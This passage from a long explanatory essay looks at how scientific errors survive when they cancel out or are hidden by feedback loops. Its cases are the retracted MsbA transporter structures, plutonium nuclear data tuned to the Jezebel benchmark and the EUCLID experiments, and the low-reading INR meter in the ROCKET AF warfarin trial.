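There was early evidence against the structures. In *A Tale of Two Transporters*, Stephan described the puzzlement when MsbA did not match the structure of a related transporter, which Kaspar Locher of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology had helped to determine. Locher called MsbA "a surprise", but praised the work. Biochemical experiments on related proteins also pointed to a different arrangement. After the retraction, when doubts were easier to voice, Christopher Higgins, who studied these transporters at Imperial College London, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong,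 but couldn't prove why". Korkhov and Tate (2009), in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, note that both of Chang's EmrE structures were completely different from a published one that another group had obtained by electron microscopy in 2003.

These doubts had little effect for years. According to Petsko, several scientists could not publish results because they seemed to contradict the X-ray structures, and at least one was denied a grant for the same reason. Petsko gives no names, so it is hard to know how common this was. But it means some of the evidence that could have corrected the structures went unpublished because the structures were already accepted.

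### Sav1866

In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a transporter from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that belongs to the same family as MsbA. Its helices were arranged in a critically different way. The disagreement alone did not show which structure was wrong, but Sav1866 also matched electron microscope images of a related human protein and the results of experiments that chemically link parts of a protein to find out which lie close together. Its fit was also much better. RCSB PDB's entry for the structure, *Multidrug ABC transporter SAV1866*, lists a resolution of 3.0 Å, an R of 25.5% and a free R of 27.2%. Chang's group retracted within about three months.

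Petsko concludes that the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it makes sense given what scientists already know about the molecule. This test is risky as a general rule because it would also count against correct but surprising structures. It works better in this case because the earlier biochemical results came from measurements that did not depend on Chang's software.

Some comparisons with known proteins would not have revealed the error. One section of MsbA resembles part of another protein, HisP, whose structure was already known. When Jeffrey overlaid the models on HisP, the wrong *S. typhimurium* model matched slightly better than the right one, with an average distance of 1.3 Å over 195 atoms against 1.5 Å over 176. Chang's group knew of the resemblance before building the models, which may have biased them towards HisP.

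### What crystallographers changed

The day after the retraction appeared, crystallographers were discussing on a mailing list which warning signs they had missed. Terwilliger (2006), who developed widely used software for finding phases, argued there that researchers should have to deposit their anomalous data so that others could repeat the analysis. Data deposited after Chang's program had run would have contained the swap, but an outsider could have tried both signs. The original detector images would not have contained the swap, because the program had not processed them.

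Terwilliger also wanted journals to require omit maps. A crystallographer makes one by leaving part of the model out from the start, then checks whether the map still shows that part. If the part appears only when the model includes it, it comes from the model rather than the data. Jeffrey recommends well-tested public software over private programs, and points to another check that the retracted structures lacked. Researchers can grow a protein with selenium in its methionines, one type of amino acid, and see whether the selenium atoms turn up where the model places them. Unlike a better R value, this directly tests the order of the chain.

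Since February 2008, the Protein Data Bank has required depositors to submit the measured amplitudes or intensities with every new X-ray structure. It also publishes validation reports and recalculates R itself, and it got 24.9% for Sav1866. Before the rule, depositors could supply far less. For some of the retracted structures, Chang's group deposited only one atom per amino acid, and it did the same for the corrected versions in 2007.

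Researchers have since used deposited data to find at least one wrong model. *The science is in the data* describes a 2015 *Nature* paper that reported a crystal of two different human proteins bound together. Two outside researchers noticed unusually poor fit values and knew that one of the proteins tends to pair with itself. They downloaded the measurements, fitted two copies of that protein instead, and got a much better fit. The original group then corrected its structure.

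## Plutonium data that gave the right answer for different reasons

Anyone who stores, machines or ships plutonium must prevent accidental chain reactions, work that engineers call criticality safety. They cannot test every tank and container with real plutonium, so they run simulations that depend on large tables of nuclear data. Physicists check these tables against experiments with known outcomes. For plutonium, two rival tables with very different numbers do equally well on the best-known check.

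A neutron that hits a plutonium nucleus can split it, which releases about three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, escape or be absorbed. The multiplication factor, k_eff, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k_eff is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and sustains itself if it is exactly 1, in which case the plutonium is critical.

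Physicists give small differences in k_eff in pcm, or hundred-thousandths, so a k_eff of 1.002 is 200 pcm above critical. That is a dangerous excess for plutonium. A few neutrons emerge some time after a nucleus splits, and while the reaction depends on them to continue, it grows slowly enough to control. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (Nobre, Capote and colleagues, 2025) gives their measured contribution as 195 pcm in Jezebel, a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Above that excess, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons.

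A simulation follows neutrons from collision to collision and looks up what can happen in a nuclear data library. The main entries for plutonium-239 are:

- **Fission:** the nucleus splits.
- **Neutrons per fission:** the average number released.
- **Elastic scattering:** the neutron bounces off and keeps nearly all its energy.
- **Inelastic scattering:** the neutron leaves some of its energy in the nucleus and comes away slower.
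- **Capture:** the nucleus absorbs the neutron without splitting.

A nuclear data library gives the chance of each reaction at every neutron energy as a cross section, measured in barns. It also lists the energies at which fission neutrons emerge. Experts compile these values by combining measurements with nuclear theory. The main American library is ENDF/B, and its European counterpart is JEFF.

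### Two libraries and one ball of plutonium

Jezebel is a near-sphere assembled from several pieces of plutonium metal, with nothing around it to reflect neutrons back. Because the shape is so simple, an error in its calculated k_eff is hard to attribute to anything except the plutonium data. *EUCLID Project Summary* (Hutchinson, Neudecker and Little, 2024) reports that ENDF/B-VIII.0 and JEFF-3.3 predict its k_eff equally well, but that the contributions of the separate reactions "differ drastically" between the two.

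Much of the difference is in scattering. At neutron energies of 2 to 3 million electronvolts (MeV), the comparison by Nobre and colleagues implies an inelastic cross section of about 1.9 barns in ENDF/B-VIII.0 and about 1.6 in JEFF-3.3, which has more elastic scattering instead. Physicists know the total cross section much better than its parts, so an evaluator who sets one kind of scattering too low will tend to set the other too high. These energies matter a great deal because many fission neutrons start out with them.

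*Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications*, a 2015 workshop report, describes how the nuclear physicist Eric Bauge compared two earlier libraries. He started with the plutonium data compiled at Bruyères-le-Châtel in France, replaced them piece by piece with those of ENDF/B-VII.1, and recalculated Jezebel's k_eff after each step. The first and last values agreed, but individual replacements shifted k_eff substantially. Mixing parts of two libraries that both work can therefore give a wrong answer. The comparison could not show whether either library was correct.

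### How tuning hides errors

Physicists can measure the k_eff of a whole assembly far more precisely than they can predict it from data on separate reactions. White (2013), in *Seeking Reproducibility in Fast Critical Assembly Experiments*, lists an uncertainty of 200 pcm for the Jezebel assembly. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, the uncertainties in the plutonium data add up to 919 pcm for the same assembly. Evaluators can therefore choose among many sets of values that fit the direct measurements, and they tend to prefer one that predicts Jezebel's k_eff correctly.

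The calculation with ENDF/B-VIII.0 differs from the Jezebel experiment by only 44 pcm. If the evaluators had ignored Jezebel, and if 919 pcm were a fair estimate of the uncertainty, they would have come this close about 4% of the time. The agreement looks even more suspicious for Godiva, a similar ball of uranium, where the difference with ENDF/B-VIII.1 is 0 pcm and the data uncertainty is 975 pcm.

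Evaluators are open about this. For ENDF/B-VIII.1, they raised the number of neutrons per fission by up to 0.1% between 1.5 and 4 MeV so that Jezebel's k_eff would equal 1. The adjustment changed k_eff by about 20 pcm, stayed well within the 0.5% uncertainty, and improved agreement with a recent direct measurement. Such a small adjustment is hard to object to on its own, but White quotes a draft paper from an international evaluation project, which concluded that significant compensating errors "must be present in most, and likely all, of the evaluations".

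Two larger revisions in the same library suggest how a pair of compensating errors can persist. New values for neutrons per fission raised Jezebel's k_eff by 100 to 150 pcm, and a new energy spectrum for the fission neutrons lowered it by 128 pcm. Both drew on new high-precision measurements. If both are improvements, the old library contained two errors that nearly cancelled, and an evaluator who corrected only one would have made the Jezebel result worse. Nobre and colleagues warn that compensating errors may still have important effects in the new library.

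Sometimes benchmarks favor different values for the same quantity. Calculations for power reactors with heavily used fuel fit better if plutonium releases more neutrons in each fission caused by a slow neutron, while those for experiments with dissolved plutonium fit better if it releases fewer. The evaluators chose a compromise value, which may be the best available, but the conflict suggests that something else is wrong in the data or the experiments.

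### Why a good benchmark result may not carry over

Suppose a library contains two values, A and B, and raising either by 1% raises a benchmark's calculated k_eff by 300 pcm. If A is 1% too low and B is 1% too high, the errors cancel and the calculated k_eff is correct. If an engineer then uses the library for a container in which only A matters, the calculated k_eff is 300 pcm too low, so the plutonium is closer to a runaway reaction than the engineer thinks. Engineers add safety margins to cover such errors, but they estimate part of the margin from benchmarks too. Because errors can offset each other, nuclear regulators also want separate tests of a simulation's components.

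Even Jezebel looks less well understood when physicists measure something other than k_eff. *IRDFF-II* (2019), which describes a data library for neutron measurements, compares calculated and measured reaction rates inside several plutonium assemblies. The k_eff values are accurate, but the reaction rates show trends not seen in uranium assemblies. The paper suggests an unrecognised fault, perhaps in the energy spectrum of the fission neutrons.

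### Searching for places where errors could hide

Los Alamos set up a project called EUCLID to find compensating errors in the plutonium data and design an experiment to reduce them. It concentrated on neutrons between 0.1 and 5 MeV. *Uncovering Where Compensating Errors Could Hide in ENDF/B-VIII.0* (2023) describes the team's search for "unconstrained physics spaces", combinations of values that evaluators could change together without contradicting either the direct measurements or the whole-system experiments. In the example above, A and B form such a space because an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other.

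The team gave machine-learning programs the results of many whole-system experiments, the matching simulations, and the direct measurements. The programs looked for patterns linking particular nuclear data to errors in the simulations. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) reports that specialists then asked whether faulty data could explain each pattern, removed known false leads, and ran the programs again.

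Machine learning had already found one real error in this way. A study of about 1,000 k_eff values pointed to the data for inelastic scattering from fluorine between 0.4 and 0.9 MeV, and evaluators found large discrepancies between those data and direct measurements. ENDF/B-VIII.0 had overestimated k_eff by about 1,700 pcm in some uranium experiments with Teflon, which contains fluorine, and new fluorine data removed more than 1,000 pcm of the excess. Direct measurements could confirm the suspected error for fluorine, but they are too imprecise to settle the question for scattering from plutonium, so EUCLID needed a new experiment.

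### Choosing an experiment with D-optimality

To compare possible experiments, the team calculated how much each would reduce the uncertainty in the data. The current uncertainties form a covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each value is and how the errors in different values are related. The sensitivity matrix *S* has a row for each value in the library and a column for each proposed measurement. Each entry gives the change in the predicted measurement when that value changes by a small amount. After the experiment, the covariance matrix becomes

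Σ′ = Σ − Σ*S*(*S*ᵀΣ*S* + Σ꜀ + Σₑ)⁻¹*S*ᵀΣ

Here Σ꜀ and Σₑ account for uncertainty in the calculation and in the experiment. The formula does not use measured results, so the team could score an experiment before building it.

The score is D-optimality, the reduction in the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant measures the volume of the region in which the true values probably lie, so an experiment with a high score would shrink this region a lot. In the example with A and B, suppose each value starts with an independent uncertainty of 1%. A physicist can either measure the benchmark's k_eff to within 100 pcm or make a different measurement, with the same sensitivity and precision, that depends only on A.

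| Measurements | Area left | Uncertainty in A | Uncertainty in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Benchmark once | 23% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Benchmark twice | 16% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| Benchmark six times | 10% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| Benchmark once, other measurement once | 10% | 0.30% | 0.42% |

A second measurement of a different kind reduces the uncertainty in A and B much more than a repetition does. No number of repetitions would bring either uncertainty below 0.7%, because the benchmark depends only on the sum of A and B. Real repetitions would help even less than the table suggests, since they usually share some errors.

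The example also shows a weakness of D-optimality. The last two rows get the same score, but six repetitions leave A and B almost as uncertain as one does. The repetitions narrow the region to a long, thin strip, which has a small area but still contains large errors that cancel. A high score therefore does not rule out compensating errors, so it makes sense to also check the individual uncertainties.

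### Two shapes and six kinds of measurement

Scoring a design required slow simulations, so the team used a statistical model to predict which designs were worth simulating. The team updated the model after each simulation, and specialists supervised the choices. The assembly had to reach a k_eff of 1, stay below 100°C and contain no more than 150 kg of plutonium. It also had to fit on Planet, a machine at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada that lifts the lower half of an assembly towards the upper half by remote control.

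The search led to two arrangements of the same steel-clad plutonium plates. The compact one was almost a cube, about 15 × 15 × 19 cm, with 384 plates and 41 kg of plutonium. The other was a slab about 40 cm wide, 38 cm high and less than 8 cm thick, with 1,033 plates and 109 kg of plutonium, more than any earlier experiment at the centre. Neutrons escape easily from a thin slab, so it needs far more plutonium to become critical. The team ran the experiments between November 2022 and January 2023.

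The team made six kinds of measurement on each arrangement:

- the conditions under which it became critical, which give k_eff
- fluctuations in the neutron count when it was below critical
- the energies of the escaping neutrons, or leakage spectrum
- how quickly chains of neutrons die out, known as Rossi-α
- how k_eff responds to small changes at particular positions
- the ratios of different reaction rates near the centre

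To measure reaction rate ratios, the researchers put thin foils of plutonium, uranium and gold inside the assembly, then used the gamma rays from the foils to work out how many reactions had occurred. According to *Reaction Rate Ratios for Recent Fast Metal Experiments with Large Plutonium Masses* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2024), a change in the fission cross section and a change in neutrons per fission always have similar effects on k_eff, within a factor of two, so k_eff can hardly separate them. The ratios help because they are orders of magnitude less sensitive to neutrons per fission than to the fission cross section. The design calculations also favoured measuring ratios over other options, such as building another critical arrangement.

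### What the measurements reduced

The team then adjusted the plutonium data to fit the results and recalculated Jezebel. So far it has reported adjustments using three of the six kinds of measurement. The bias is the difference between the calculated and measured k_eff.

| EUCLID measurements used | Data uncertainty for Jezebel | Bias for Jezebel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 919 pcm | −44 pcm |
| k_eff | 388 pcm | −48 pcm |
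| Leakage spectra | 601 pcm | −57 pcm |
| Reaction ratios | 888 pcm | −246 pcm |
| All three | 342 pcm | −121 pcm |

Measuring k_eff did most of the work. Adding the spectra and ratios lowered the uncertainty by only another 46 pcm, so someone interested only in Jezebel might have thought them hardly worth the trouble. They look much more useful in the uncertainties of the separate reactions:

| Measurement | Fission | Neutrons per fission | Elastic | Inelastic | Capture |
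|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_eff, compact | 31.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| k_eff, slab | 31.8% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Leakage spectrum, compact | 14.1% | 2.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0.3% |
| Leakage spectrum, slab | 13.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Reaction ratios, compact | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Reaction ratios, slab | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| All together | 35.3% | 5.4% | 20.7% | 30.6% | 0.7% |

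Hutchinson and colleagues label these figures as maximum reductions, so the typical effect may be smaller. For fission, either k_eff measurement alone reduces the uncertainty by more than 31%, and all six rows together reduce it by only 35.3%, so the measurements are mostly redundant. For inelastic scattering, the compact assembly's k_eff alone gives a reduction of only 5.2%, but everything together gives 30.6%, slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions. The team concluded that k_eff experiments alone could not have reduced the scattering uncertainties this much.

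EUCLID reduced the scope for compensating errors mainly in fission and scattering. The uncertainties in capture and in neutrons per fission barely shrank, so an error in either could still offset an error elsewhere.

### The worse fit to Jezebel

With all three kinds of measurement, the bias for Jezebel grew from −44 to −121 pcm. The old agreement may have depended on offsetting errors, and EUCLID may have removed one of them.

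The numbers are too small to support this. The remaining data uncertainty of 342 pcm and the Jezebel experiment's uncertainty of 200 pcm combine to about 400 pcm, so both biases are well within the expected range. The adjustment also changed the data by only about a fifth of their stated uncertainty. For the same reason, the larger bias does not show that the adjusted data are worse. The comparison also unfairly favors the old values, because evaluators chose them with benchmarks such as Jezebel in mind, whereas this adjustment used only the new experiments.

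The reaction ratios seem to cause most of the shift. On their own they move the bias to −246 pcm while removing only 31 pcm of uncertainty. Of the 12 ratios compared with simulations, nine agreed within two standard deviations, but two, both involving neutron capture in gold, were more than three away. In the compact assembly, the measured gold ratio was 0.102 and the simulated one 0.079. The error could be in the plutonium data, the gold data or the measurement. A different kind of measurement has its own errors, and an adjustment that gives it too much weight can transfer them to the plutonium data.

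*Fast neutron leakage spectra of the EUCLID experiment* reports that the leakage spectra agreed with the simulations within one to two standard deviations. These spectra were the most useful measurement for scattering, which shows that a measurement can rule out many offsetting errors without contradicting the existing prediction.

Later analysis found a possible error. According to Hutterer, the EUCLID data showed an overestimate of more than 10% in one variable that describes scattering from plutonium-239, and physicists are examining it more closely. The article does not name the variable, but the two libraries' inelastic cross sections differ by a similar amount.

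### Measuring the reflector too

Nobre and colleagues still list the balance between elastic and inelastic scattering in plutonium-239 as an open problem in the new American library, one that may need additional targeted measurements. The group that produced the library also decided not to publish a version with mathematically adjusted data.

PARADIGM, a follow-on project at Los Alamos, aims to halve the uncertainty in the plutonium data for slower neutrons, with energies between 1,000 and 600,000 electronvolts, in three years rather than the 25 it might otherwise take. Neudecker (2025), in *Designing experiments predicted to significantly reduce uncertainties on a chosen application*, explains that existing whole-system experiments would come close to halving the uncertainty on paper, but the team does not fully trust them.

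An earlier experiment called Zeus shows why the old process was so slow. In 1998, it tested uranium in a similar energy range, surrounded by copper to reflect neutrons. The calculated k_eff was wrong by about ten times the experimental uncertainty, and physicists took about 25 years to halve the discrepancy. The uranium and copper data were both poor, and physicists could not tell from a single k_eff how much of the error came from each.

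PARADIGM also uses a copper reflector, this time around plutonium, but its plan includes separate measurements of copper, which should make it harder for an error in the copper data to mask one in the plutonium data. The team considered 20 possible measurements of individual reactions and six possible whole-system experiments. It used D-optimality to choose them in pairs, so that each experiment's score depended on what the other would measure (Cutler and Neudecker, 2025).

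By July 2025 the team had run experiments in Nevada and was analysing reaction data from Los Alamos's neutron source, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Finding the best experiment combinations to refine nuclear data* (2025). The same source now has a detector array that records elastic and inelastic scattering at the same time. Winkelbauer's *Nuclear Data Activities at LANSCE* (2026) describes the array's precision as unprecedented. Such measurements on plutonium could test the two libraries' scattering values without relying on k_eff.

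## A blood-test meter that misread in the ROCKET AF trial

Nuclear data evaluators adjust their values until a simulation matches measurements of a ball of plutonium. Doctors in ROCKET AF, a large drug trial, similarly adjusted patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, until a portable meter showed the right value. The meter tended to read low, so a doctor who followed it carefully could give too much warfarin.

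### The trial and its meter

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke, so many patients take a drug that slows clotting but also makes them bleed more easily. One such drug, warfarin, requires regular blood tests because the right dose varies from person to person and from month to month. Rivaroxaban, sold as Xarelto, is taken at a fixed dose without these tests. ROCKET AF randomly assigned 14,264 patients at 1,178 sites in 45 countries to rivaroxaban or warfarin. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016), the trial provided the main evidence for approving rivaroxaban for atrial fibrillation in 2011.

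The blood test measures how long a sample takes to clot. Laboratories use reagents of different strengths, so they convert the time to an international normalised ratio, or INR:

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI

The exponent ISI corrects for the reagent's sensitivity. People who take no blood thinner have an INR of about 1. The trial's doctors aimed for 2.5 and tried to keep patients between 2 and 3, because clots become more likely below that range and bleeding more likely above it.

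Neither doctors nor patients were supposed to know who was taking which drug, so every patient took one real drug and a placebo version of the other. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016), the meter displayed only a seven-digit code, which the doctor entered into a central telephone or web system. The system returned the real INR for patients on warfarin and an invented one for patients on rivaroxaban. To protect the blinding, the organisers told sites to use no other INR test except in an emergency. This removed a doctor's usual option of ordering a second test when a reading seemed doubtful.

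The main results, in events per 100 patient-years, were:

| Outcome | Rivaroxaban | Warfarin | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or clot elsewhere, while on the drug | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.79 (0.66–0.96) |
| Stroke or clot elsewhere, all patients as assigned | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.88 (0.74–1.03) |
| Major or other clinically relevant bleeding | 14.91 | 14.52 | 1.03 (0.96–1.11) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.67 (0.47–0.93) |
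| Fatal bleeding | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.50 (0.31–0.79) |

A hazard ratio below 1 favours rivaroxaban. The trial's first aim was to show that rivaroxaban was not much worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and clots. This required the top of the confidence interval to be below 1.46, and it was well below that.

### How a feedback loop hides a misreading

Suppose the meter reads low by a fixed fraction *b*, so it shows *m* = (1 − *b*)·*t* when the true INR is *t*. The doctor adjusts the dose until *m* is 2.5, and the true INR is then *t* = 2.5/(1 − *b*).

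| Meter reads low by | Recorded INR | True INR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 13% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

When a meter reads 20% low, the doctor's dosing raises the true INR to 0.625 above the target. The meter then under-reads by the same 0.625, so the recorded value is exactly on target. Similarly, a thermostat whose thermometer reads low keeps the room too warm while displaying the temperature set on the dial.

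The doctor makes the second error in response to the first, so the second error grows with the first. If the meter starts to read even lower, the doctor raises the dose further and the record still shows 2.5.

The usual measure of how well doctors manage warfarin is time in therapeutic range, the share of time that a patient's INR is between 2 and 3. Piccini, Hellkamp and colleagues calculated it for ROCKET AF from the meter's readings, according to a 2014 abstract listed by Stanford Health Care. In the idealised loop above, that measure would be 100% no matter how badly the meter misread.

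The actual trial differed from the idealised loop. *Practical use of dabigatran etexilate for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* reports a mean time in range of only 55%, so the quality check looked mediocre rather than normal. The organisers sent reminders about the target but gave no specific dosing instructions, and many readings below 2 went uncorrected. The average misreading was about 13%, which in the idealised loop gives a true INR of 2.9, still inside the target range.

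### What the laboratory samples showed

The trial had a redundant measurement that nobody had planned as one. At weeks 12 and 24, staff drew blood for a central laboratory, mainly to study how rivaroxaban affects clotting time. Years later, Bayer, which markets rivaroxaban outside the United States, converted the results to INRs and compared them with the meter's readings from the same visits. At week 12 it had both values for 5,766 patients on warfarin:

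| INR | Meter | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 33.7% | 23.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| Above 4 | 5.4% | 13.3% |

The meter's readings put patients below the range almost twice as often as above it, but laboratory tests showed more above it (35%) than below it (24%). When the European Medicines Agency first assessed the trial, it worried mainly about INRs that were too low.

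The share of patients in range differs by only 7 percentage points between the two methods, which makes the meter look more accurate than it was. The meter showed 1,061 patients as in range when the laboratory results were outside it, nearly all of them above. It also showed 665 patients as out of range, nearly all of them below, when the laboratory results were in range. The meter therefore misclassified 1,726 patients, or 30%, but the two kinds of error largely offset each other, so its count of patients in range was off by only 396.

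These figures also give a rough estimate of how the fault affected patients. If doctors respond to a displayed number the same way whether or not it is accurate, patients' true INRs with an accurate meter would have been distributed much like the "Meter" column. The fault would then have about doubled the share of patients above 3, from 18% to 35%, and cut the share below 2 by 10 percentage points. This is only an inference, because laboratory tests also have random errors and nobody ran the trial with a better meter.

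How often the meter misread depends heavily on how a misreading is defined. Its manufacturer, Alere, had told customers that the problem would leave more than 99% of results unaffected. Bayer used a criterion adapted from an international standard, which counts a reading as discrepant if it differs from the laboratory value by more than 30%, or by more than 0.5 when the laboratory value is below 2. About 13% of readings were discrepant by this criterion. But a meter that read exactly 20% low every time would produce no discrepancies, so the criterion is nearly useless for detecting the kind of steady error that a feedback loop hides. When the readings are sorted into the four bands of the table, 34% fall in a lower band than the laboratory value and 4% in a higher one.

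Large misreadings were mostly temporary. At week 12 the meter read at least two bands too low for 273 patients, but only 39 patients had such a reading at both visits. That is about three times as many as expected by chance, so some patients did have a persistent problem. For the rest, the cycle of readings and dose changes had less time to settle, although a single low reading can still lead a doctor to raise a dose that needs lowering.

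### Opposite biases for bleeding and strokes

Too much warfarin causes extra bleeding in the warfarin group, which makes rivaroxaban look safer than it is. It may also prevent some strokes caused by clots, which would make rivaroxaban look less effective than it is. The Hospitalist's *FDA says ROCKET AF trial results hold up* (2016) describes both biases. The second bias is less certain, because the trial's main outcome also counted strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, and excess warfarin makes those more common.

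Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who had served on the FDA panel that evaluated the trial, said in MDedge's *New ROCKET-AF review claims faulty INR monitoring device didn't affect results* that any overestimate of rivaroxaban's safety would "likely be counterbalanced by underestimation of efficacy". This may be right about the overall verdict, but the two biases do not cancel within the bleeding comparison or the stroke comparison. Suppose the meter's errors increased bleeding on warfarin by 10% and prevented 10% of strokes in the same patients. Correcting for this would raise the ratio of bleeding on rivaroxaban to bleeding on warfarin from 1.03 to 1.13, and lower the ratio for strokes from 0.88 to 0.79. Both published ratios would be wrong. A regulator weighing them together might still approve the drug, but a doctor treating someone who bleeds easily needs an accurate bleeding ratio.

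Low-quality warfarin treatment raises a separate problem for a trial that aims to show a new drug is not much worse than an old one, because such a trial assumes the old drug works as well as it did in earlier studies. Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM: Should FDA approve rivaroxaban based on ROCKET-AF?* reports that Fleming and Emerson raised this objection, and that the FDA was concerned about the low time in range. If the meter led to higher warfarin doses that prevented more clots, it made warfarin harder to match on that outcome.

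### Reanalyses with and without the samples

In December 2014 Alere warned that the meter could give INR readings that were much too low in patients with certain conditions, including severe anaemia, infections and chronic inflammation. The FDA classed this as its most serious level of recall, although the meters stayed on the market. *Rivaroxaban, Is It Really Better Than Warfarin for Non-valvular Atrial Fib?* (Modest, 2016) states that Alere had received 18,924 malfunction reports, some from before the trial began. Bayer informed the European regulator in September 2015, after someone outside the companies pointed out that the recall might apply to the trial's meters.

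Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology reported in December 2015 that the investigators' first reanalysis left the trial's conclusions unchanged. Bayer gave the European Medicines Agency three similar analyses, which excluded patients with the conditions named in the recall, or the periods when patients had those conditions. The strictest excluded about 31% of patients and raised the bleeding ratio from 1.03 to 1.08 (interval 0.99 to 1.17).

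The first analyses assumed that the meter misread only in patients with those conditions. Kaul had urged the investigators to test this assumption against laboratory INRs. The European regulator learned of the stored results during calls with Bayer and asked for the comparison, which showed that the meter read low to much the same degree in patients without the conditions. The first analyses had therefore excluded patients who were no more affected than those who remained. Bayer still maintained that these analyses were the soundest assessment available. It argued that the trial had not been designed to validate the meter, and that little could be learned from two visits about a treatment that lasted 580 days on average.

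At week 12, the laboratory had found an INR above 4 in 767 samples, and the meter had shown less than 3 for 219 of them. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Robert Powell, a pharmacist at the University of North Carolina, asked how many patients had suffered major bleeding as a result. Patel, Hellkamp and Fox (2016), in *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial*, replied for the investigators with a new analysis that used the samples to exclude every patient with a discrepant reading. Among the remaining patients, whose readings agreed at both visits, the ratio was 1.06 (0.78 to 1.45) for strokes and clots and 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) for bleeding.

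Removing the affected patients lowered the bleeding ratio and raised the stroke ratio, the opposite of what should have happened if overdosing had distorted the trial. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the test was weak. It used the 30% criterion, so it left in most patients whose meters read moderately low, and it could include only patients who had stayed in the trial long enough to give both samples. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a fully informative analysis would need laboratory values from throughout the trial, which do not exist. The paired samples covered 6% of all the meter tests.

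Their better argument was that warfarin patients with discrepant readings had more strokes as well as more bleeding. Overdosing would explain the bleeding but not the strokes, so these patients may have been sicker. Patients on rivaroxaban offered a kind of negative control, because nobody used the meter to adjust their dose. Those with discrepant readings also bled more, but they had fewer strokes. Rivaroxaban itself lengthens clotting time by an amount that depends on the test, so discrepant readings in this group may partly reflect higher levels of the drug in the blood. That would explain both results and make the group a poor control.

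### How large the effect was

The European Medicines Agency asked for an estimate of the extra bleeding. Among patients with samples from both visits, those whose meter reading was at least one band too low each time had 14.63 bleeding events per 100 patient-years, against 12.21 for the others, a ratio of 1.20. The agency took this, the largest increase in that comparison, and applied it to 34% of the warfarin group. The excess would then have multiplied the group's bleeding rate by

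1 + 0.34 × 0.20 ≈ 1.07

Dividing the observed rate of 14.52 by this factor gives 13.60, and the ratio of rivaroxaban to warfarin rises from 1.03 to 1.10. For major bleeding alone, the ratio rises from 1.04 to 1.08.

This estimate could be too high, because the patients with low readings may have been more likely to bleed anyway. It could also be too low, because it counts someone with a reading of 2.5 and a true INR of 2.9 as unaffected. Both values fall between 2 and 3, but the feedback loop has raised that patient's dose too. Scaling the original interval by the same factor would give roughly 1.02 to 1.19, so even this modest correction might have changed the result from "no clear difference" to slightly more bleeding on rivaroxaban. That calculation ignores the considerable uncertainty in the correction. The difference would be about 1.3 events per 100 patient-years, most of them not major.

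The agency concluded that the balance of benefits and risks was unchanged, and it had evidence that didn't depend on the meter. The rate of major bleeding on warfarin was 3.5% in ROCKET AF, compared with 3.6%, 3.1% and 3.4% in the main trials of three competing drugs. Those trials enrolled different patients, but if the meter had caused a great deal of bleeding, the rate in ROCKET AF should have been noticeably higher. Rivaroxaban's advantage in the most serious bleeding was also too large for the fault to explain easily. To explain the whole difference in fatal bleeding, the meter would have to have caused half of all such deaths on warfarin, but the agency's calculation attributes only about 8% of them to it.

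The FDA ran its own clinical, statistical and pharmacological reviews and also found that the meter read 13% low on average. In October 2016 it concluded that the effects on strokes and bleeding were "minimal". Deborah Cohen, who had investigated the trial for the medical journal *The BMJ*, was not fully convinced. In MedPage Today's *FDA Reaffirms Safety and Efficacy of Rivaroxaban* (2016), she pointed out that the FDA's own modelling allowed for a major bleeding ratio as high as 1.16, up from 1.05. The regulators' conclusion still seems better supported. The meter probably made rivaroxaban look somewhat safer than it was, but two regulators looked for a large effect and did not find one.

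*The BMJ* also criticised how the companies had handled the fault. Both regulators told the journal that they had not known the trial used the recalled meter, according to CBS News, and the head of the European agency called for independent research. In September 2016 *The BMJ* alleged that Janssen, which ran the trial, had started a programme during the trial to check doubtful readings and had not told regulators. The Hospitalist reports that the journal alleged Bayer also knew of the programme, but The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that Bayer did not know. If Janssen did check readings during the trial, it had a chance to find the error while doctors could still correct the doses. Neale's *FDA: No More Chances for Embattled Coagulation Monitoring System* (2016) reports that Alere withdrew the meter in July 2016, after the FDA found the company's evidence for a software fix inadequate.

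### Reversed group codes in a COPD trial

A clinical trial can also go badly wrong because of a single error that nothing offsets. In 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* published a trial of a support programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult. Hanan Aboumatar and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University randomly assigned 240 patients either to usual care or to a programme in which specially trained nurses helped them manage the disease for three months. They reported that patients in the programme averaged 0.72 COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits over six months, compared with 1.40 for those receiving usual care.

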